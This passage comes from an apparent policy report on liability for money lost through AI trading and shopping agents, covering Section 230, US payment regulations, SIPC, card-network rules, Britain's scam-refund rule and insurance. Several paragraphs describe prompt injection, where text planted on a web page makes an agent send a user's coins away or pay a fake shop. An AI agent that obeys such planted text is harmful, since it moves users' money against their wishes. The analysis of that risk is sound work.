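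The fee helps her only a little. If the store keeps 30% of each payment, it has received $18 after three months, and under the reasoning in *Kapil* she could recover no more than that as restitution. The casino ruling would help her if selling the agent was illegal, perhaps because its maker lacked a required licence, and the law also punished whoever processed the payments. It might also help if the $20,000 had gone through a wallet that the store ran, since the store would then have acted as a payment company in the theft itself.

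A store that holds a victim's money is even more exposed to liability. In a case about scammers who persuaded people to hand over Google Play gift cards, a judge dismissed several claims but allowed those related to conversion (wrongfully taking or keeping someone else's property), according to Mealey's *Judge Dismisses All Claims Except Conversion In Google Gift Card Scam Suit* (2026).

If the store also supplies the model, it matters who caused the theft. A dishonest maker could write ordinary code that copies the private key and use the store's model only to chat with the customer. The model would then have contributed almost nothing to the theft, and the store could defend itself much as if it had only listed the agent.

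Even if an agent's maker is honest, an instruction planted on a web page might cause the store's model to send the user's coins away. Section 230 protects a company only from claims over information that someone else provides. Because the store's own model would have written the transfer order, the store would find it hard to argue that the attacker provided all of that information.

In two March 2026 rulings on investment scams, the outcome depended on whether the plaintiffs had alleged that Meta helped to create the ads. In *Bouck v. Meta*, victims of a scheme to push up the price of a Chinese penny stock argued that Meta's AI tools had helped to produce the ads that drew them in. The judge held that this defeated Meta's Section 230 defence, according to *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet's blog, 2026). A day later, Eslinger (2026) reported in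 *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now* that a judge had dismissed a similar suit because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped to create the ads.

A court in Munich has reasoned similarly about search results. According to Techdirt, it ordered Google to keep false claims about two publishers out of its AI-written summaries, and treated the summaries as Google's own content. This was a temporary order from a regional court about reputational harm, so it is only weak evidence of how a German court would treat a payment order written by a model.

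The user would still have to show that the store did something wrong. If the store had measured its model obeying planted instructions at close to the 14% rate that Wang and Saxena found, she could argue that the store was careless to let the model move money without asking her. The store could reply that no model resists every attack, and that she had switched approvals off.

She would also have to get past a rule in California and many other states that usually denies compensation for carelessness or a defective product when the only harm is financial. She could argue that the coins were her property and that she lost them just as she would have if the agent had burned her banknotes. In Europe the store would count as the maker of a component under the Product Liability Directive, but she would again have to explain why a theft counts as damage. The European Commission proposed a separate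 directive to make fault easier to prove in claims over AI but withdrew it in 2025.

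## Who reimburses or insures the user's loss?

Someone who loses money through an agent will probably complain to the broker first, but is unlikely to be reimbursed under the broker's terms. Finder compared the disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull and found that all five put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Public makes customers solely responsible for checking an agent's instructions before activating it.

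If the broker refuses to reimburse the loss, the customer can try investor compensation, the rules on bank and card payments, and insurance. Whether the customer recovers the money often depends more on how it left the account than on what the agent did wrong.

### When a broker fails

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) is a US nonprofit that protects customers when a member broker fails and customers' assets are missing. It covers up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 in cash. SIPC protects only the broker's custody of customers' cash and securities. It tries to restore what was in the account when the liquidation began and does not make up for a fall in value.

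Suppose an agent spends $5,000 of a customer's money on shares that fall to $3,000. If the broker stays in business, SIPC pays nothing. If the broker fails and the shares are missing, SIPC works to replace them, but the customer still bears the $2,000 loss.

A customer of a failed broker can also claim for trades they never authorised. The US government's investor education page *Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC)* describes these claims as among the most frequent and most difficult that arise when a broker fails. The customer has to prove that the trades were unauthorised, which would be hard for someone who had given an agent standing permission to trade.

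SIPC also does not cover some of the assets that agents trade. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, it does not protect foreign exchange positions, or crypto investment contracts that are not registered with the SEC.

### Payments from a bank account

US law gives consumers much more protection when money is stolen from a bank account. Regulation E, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, covers debit cards, prepaid cards and most electronic transfers from a consumer's account. The eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits the loss to $50 for a customer who reports a stolen card or code within two business days of learning of the theft. After that the limit is usually $500. But a customer who takes more than 60 days to report a theft shown on a bank statement can be liable for all the later transfers that a prompt report would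 have prevented.

Regulation E does not cover a transfer whose main purpose is to buy or sell securities through a regulated broker. The CFPB's *§ 1005.3 Coverage* gives the example of a phone order to a stockbroker. A share order placed by an agent is much the same, so a customer can't use Regulation E to undo a mistaken one.

If a thief gets into a brokerage account and sends the cash to another bank, Regulation E probably covers the transfer. If the thief instead makes the account buy worthless shares at a high price, as the 3Commas thieves did with crypto tokens, the exemption for securities probably applies, even if the victim loses the same amount. A broker that stops agents from withdrawing money therefore prevents only the first kind of theft, which the law would probably refund anyway.

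Wire transfers are also outside Regulation E. Under state law, an unauthorised wire is generally binding on the customer if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, according to the law firm Goodwin's guide *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026).

A user's protection when an agent loses money from a wallet depends on who holds the money. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* count any firm that directly or indirectly holds a consumer's account as a financial institution, so a company that keeps a balance for an agent to spend may have a bank's duties. A wallet that only stores the user's card details isn't a prepaid account, and the rules for each card apply. If the user alone controls a crypto wallet, such as the one Lobstar Wilde used to send its $250,000 "tip", no firm holds an account and the user has nobody to ask for a refund.

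### Did the customer authorise it?

Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or code to, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person was no longer authorised. If a customer lends a debit card to a relative to buy $50 of groceries and the relative spends $600, the customer bears the full $600.

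Goodwin applies the same rule to AI agents and regards it as largely settled that a user who hands over credentials is responsible for what follows, even when the agent goes beyond what the user intended.

The regulation's definition of a "person" supports this reading because it includes people and organisations but not software. If an agent makes a payment, either the company behind it initiated the transfer using access the customer gave it, or the customer initiated the transfer using the agent as a tool. In either case, the customer seems to bear the loss.

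CBA, the trade body for US retail banks, is less sure, writing that existing consumer protections have "an uncertain application" to agents' payments. *New Reg E Liability* (2026), by another law firm, Dickinson Bradshaw, warns that banks may have to cover agents' mistakes because they must also correct "incorrect" transfers. Calling a transfer incorrect seems a stretch when the bank sent exactly the amount it was told to send. The CFPB had issued no rule or guidance on AI agents by November, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) by Chargeflow, which helps merchants fight payment disputes.

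Customers may have a better argument when the agent never receives their card details. Visa offers credentials that only a particular agent can use. Regulation E defines an access device as something the consumer may use to make transfers, so a customer could argue that such a credential isn't an access device and that they never handed one over. The dispute would then depend on whether the agent had actual authority. An agent told to spend $50 plainly has no authority to pay $5,000. Nobody seems to have tested this argument in court.

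Customers who withdraw an agent's authority can protect themselves from later payments by telling the bank as well as the AI company. Under Regulation E, a customer remains responsible for payments by a person they once authorized until they notify the bank.

### Credit card disputes

Credit cards fall under Regulation Z, which caps the customer's liability for unauthorised use at $50. It is harder for customers to show that a payment was unauthorised under Regulation Z than under Regulation E, because Regulation Z treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. A merchant who sees a valid credential and a plausible order can easily argue that the agent appeared to have authority.

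But credit card customers can also dispute a purchase, whether or not they authorised it, if the goods never arrive, if they didn't accept them, or if the merchant didn't deliver what it had agreed to. So someone who authorised an agent to shop may lose nothing if a fake shop fools it.

This helps less when the merchant did everything correctly. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a connecting flight within all the user's limits but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The airline has delivered what it sold. The user could argue that the instruction obviously required a usable ticket, but that is mainly a complaint against the agent's provider. Goodwin expects courts to decide such cases individually, based on what the user asked for and what records exist.

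Goodwin also expects some customers who simply regret a purchase to report it as a failed delivery. The card issuer credits the customer after a reasonable investigation, and the merchant usually bears the loss. A large merchant can pass that risk to the agent's provider by contract, but a small one probably can't.

### Visa's and Mastercard's rules for agents

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released its framework for agents' payments on 18 April 2026. Agent providers must register with Visa, verify the user's instructions and keep records of them.

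According to Chargeflow, the 24 October edition of Visa's rules makes the cardholder responsible for any actions the agent's provider takes. This is the most important clause for customers. The agent may use only criteria the cardholder set, and each instruction must have an expiry date. The provider must keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days, and Visa can disqualify a provider that breaks the rules.

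Visa's rules are mainly a contract among banks, merchants and payment companies, so that clause can't remove rights that federal law gives to cardholders. A customer can still dispute a charge for goods that never arrived. Goodwin adds that complying with the network's rules doesn't protect a provider from customers who claim that its agent exceeded their instructions. The clause probably matters most where the law doesn't address the problem, such as when an agent buys the wrong size of a genuine product.

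Mastercard requires clear user intent, secure credentials and an agent that others can verify, but its published principles don't cover who is liable. It has worked with Google to develop a tamper-resistant record that links a customer's identity and intent to the purchase. Neither network has created a separate way to dispute an agent's purchase.

TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* explains why the existing dispute process is a poor fit for agent purchases. The process depends on whether the cardholder authorised the transaction, but an agent can misread an instruction such as "under $500 at travel merchants" while staying within the limit and paying a legitimate airline. Visa's records preserve the order but not the reasoning that produced it. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, from the large payment processor Worldpay, also describes liability as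 largely unresolved beyond straightforward fraud.

A law that the European Commission proposed on 11 November may settle part of this question for shopping. Customers would choose whether an agent must confirm every purchase, only some, or none, and would keep their consumer rights in each case. The proposal excludes financial services, so it would not help someone whose agent made bad trades.

### Britain makes payment firms pay

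The UK has gone further than the US by making payment firms refund some payments that customers authorised. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster tricks someone into sending money from their own account. Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required firms to refund most victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The firm that sent the money and the firm that received it each pay half. Firms can deduct up to £100 from the refund and can refuse customers who were not careful enough, but neither exception applies to people whose vulnerability made it harder to protect themselves.

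The rule is a fairly direct test of whether making intermediaries pay changes what they do. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, compared the rule's first year with 2023.

| Measure | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Value of scams in a typical month | 2023 level | About 21% lower, or £73 million a year |
| Scam payments per month | About 39,600 | About 34,700 |
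| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Yearly losses on payments abroad, outside the rule | £21 million (2023) | £60 million (2025) |
| Yearly losses on payments to crypto exchanges, outside the rule | £59 million (2023) | £153 million (2025) |

PSR (2026) reports that firms returned 88% of the money, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026. That figure covers only claims within the rule, while Frontier's 65% includes many scams outside it. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) gives 97% for claims within the rule, presumably after excluding amounts that firms may lawfully withhold. A victim whose payment qualifies will probably get most of it back, but many payments don't qualify.

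The fall in losses also needs careful interpretation. The banking industry reported a rise in scam claims in 2025, but it counts claims by the date firms closed them, so its total includes many older scams. Frontier counted scams by the date they happened, which suits the question better. However, it included only scams that victims reported within six months, and victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them. Frontier therefore could not judge the effect on investment scams, the kind closest to fake trading apps.

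Every firm came under the rule at once, so Frontier had no comparison group like the European traders in Heimer and Simsek's study. Instead, it compared the firms with one another. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some didn't cut theirs at all. Part of this difference may be chance, because firms with an unusually bad year often improve the next year anyway.

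Firms' actions are better evidence. Firms that already refunded victims under a voluntary code mostly described refining their existing controls. Firms outside the code, which had refunded much less, more often described new investment. One told Frontier that the rule prompted a review led by its chief executive, after which it added machine-learning models and began holding risky payments. It called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". The firms whose refund costs rose most made the biggest changes, as one would expect if those costs were the cause.

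The firms' extra costs were £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The net benefit is much smaller if the rule also pushed fraud elsewhere. When Frontier added £18 million for scams that victims had yet to report and subtracted the whole £39 million rise in losses on payments abroad, the net benefit fell to between minus £4 million and £8 million. Frontier still thinks the true figure is positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

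There is little sign so far that refunds have made people careless. Firms rejected about 3% of claims for lack of caution, but only 24% of consumers knew about the refund policy, so most had no reason to behave differently.

A similar rule for agents would probably make brokers and banks check agents more carefully before connecting them, but it might also make them refuse to connect them. Goodwin notes that banks can already limit the use of their cards by agents. Some thefts would also move to crypto wallets, as some scams seem to have moved to payments abroad. The present rule protects a consumer who has been deceived, so it isn't clear that it covers a payment an agent sends after planted text deceives the agent. The UK Treasury asked in July whether its payment rules need to change for agents, and had published no response by mid-November.

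### Insurance

Insurance usually protects the company that buys it, so it gives users limited help. A liability policy held by an agent's maker pays what the maker legally owes to other people. If the maker's terms validly leave trading losses with the customer, the maker owes nothing for those losses, and its insurer doesn't have to cover them.

Such a policy matters more when the maker is clearly liable and can't pay. Suppose a bug costs 100 customers $5,000 each, and the maker has $50,000. Without insurance, the customers would get back 10% of their money. A $1 million policy could repay them all if it covered losses caused by AI. If the maker had only a general business policy that excluded those losses, customers would still get back just 10%. Liability insurers also normally refuse to pay for deliberate theft by the company they insure.

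A policy that paid the customer directly, whoever was at fault, would be more useful. The insurer could cover malfunctions that are easy to define, such as duplicate orders or purchases above a set limit, but it could not sensibly promise to refund every losing trade. Because it would bear the losses it covered, it would have the same reason as Britain's payment firms to check agents and watch their payments. It would want to test the agent before insuring it and again when the model changed, and to see the logs after a claim.

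Anyone who sees "insured" on an agent's page should check who the policy would pay and which losses it excludes.

### A $5,000 loss with four causes

Suppose an American customer loses $5,000 through an agent, and nobody made her any special promises.

| Cause | Who probably bears the loss | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| An agent from a store sends $5,000 from her bank account to its dishonest maker | Her bank, except for $50 if she reports it promptly | Whether the bank can rely on her having given the agent access |
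| An agent buys $50,000 of a stock instead of $500, and the price falls 10% | She does, unless the broker's order checks were unreasonable | Whether the agent's maker owes her damages |
| Planted text makes an agent pay a fake shop $5,000 by credit card, and nothing arrives | The fake shop's side of the card system | Little, though a debit card would raise the question of authority |
| An agent follows its strategy and loses $5,000 | She does | Whether its maker has an investment adviser's duties |

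In the theft case, her best argument is the CFPB's official comment that a transfer is unauthorised if someone got the card or code from the consumer by fraud. A maker who built the agent to steal fits that description. Her case is weaker if the company was honest and one of its employees took the money, because she gave the company access willingly. She would then have a good claim against the company, which can be identified and may be insured. The store that listed the agent would probably owe her nothing unless it had misled her about its checks.

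It is hardest to say who should cover the loss from the mistaken order. She would have lost about $50 anyway on the $500 she meant to invest, so the mistake cost her about $4,950. SIPC doesn't cover this because no assets are missing, and Regulation E exempts the share purchase. An order 100 times the intended size might still look normal to the broker if she had the money in the account. That leaves a claim against the agent's maker, whose terms probably exclude the loss, and a court would have to decide whether the exclusion holds.

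She is best protected against the fake shop, since the credit card rules don't require her to prove why the agent bought from it. If the shop has vanished, its bank or payment processor usually covers the refund. But if the planted text had sent the agent to a genuine shop that delivered a genuine $5,000 watch she didn't want, she would depend on the shop's returns policy or on a claim against the agent's provider.

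She bears the loss from the bad strategy in every system described here, including Britain's, because nobody deceived her and nothing malfunctioned. To recover it, she would need to show that someone with a duty to her recommended the strategy or lied about its record.
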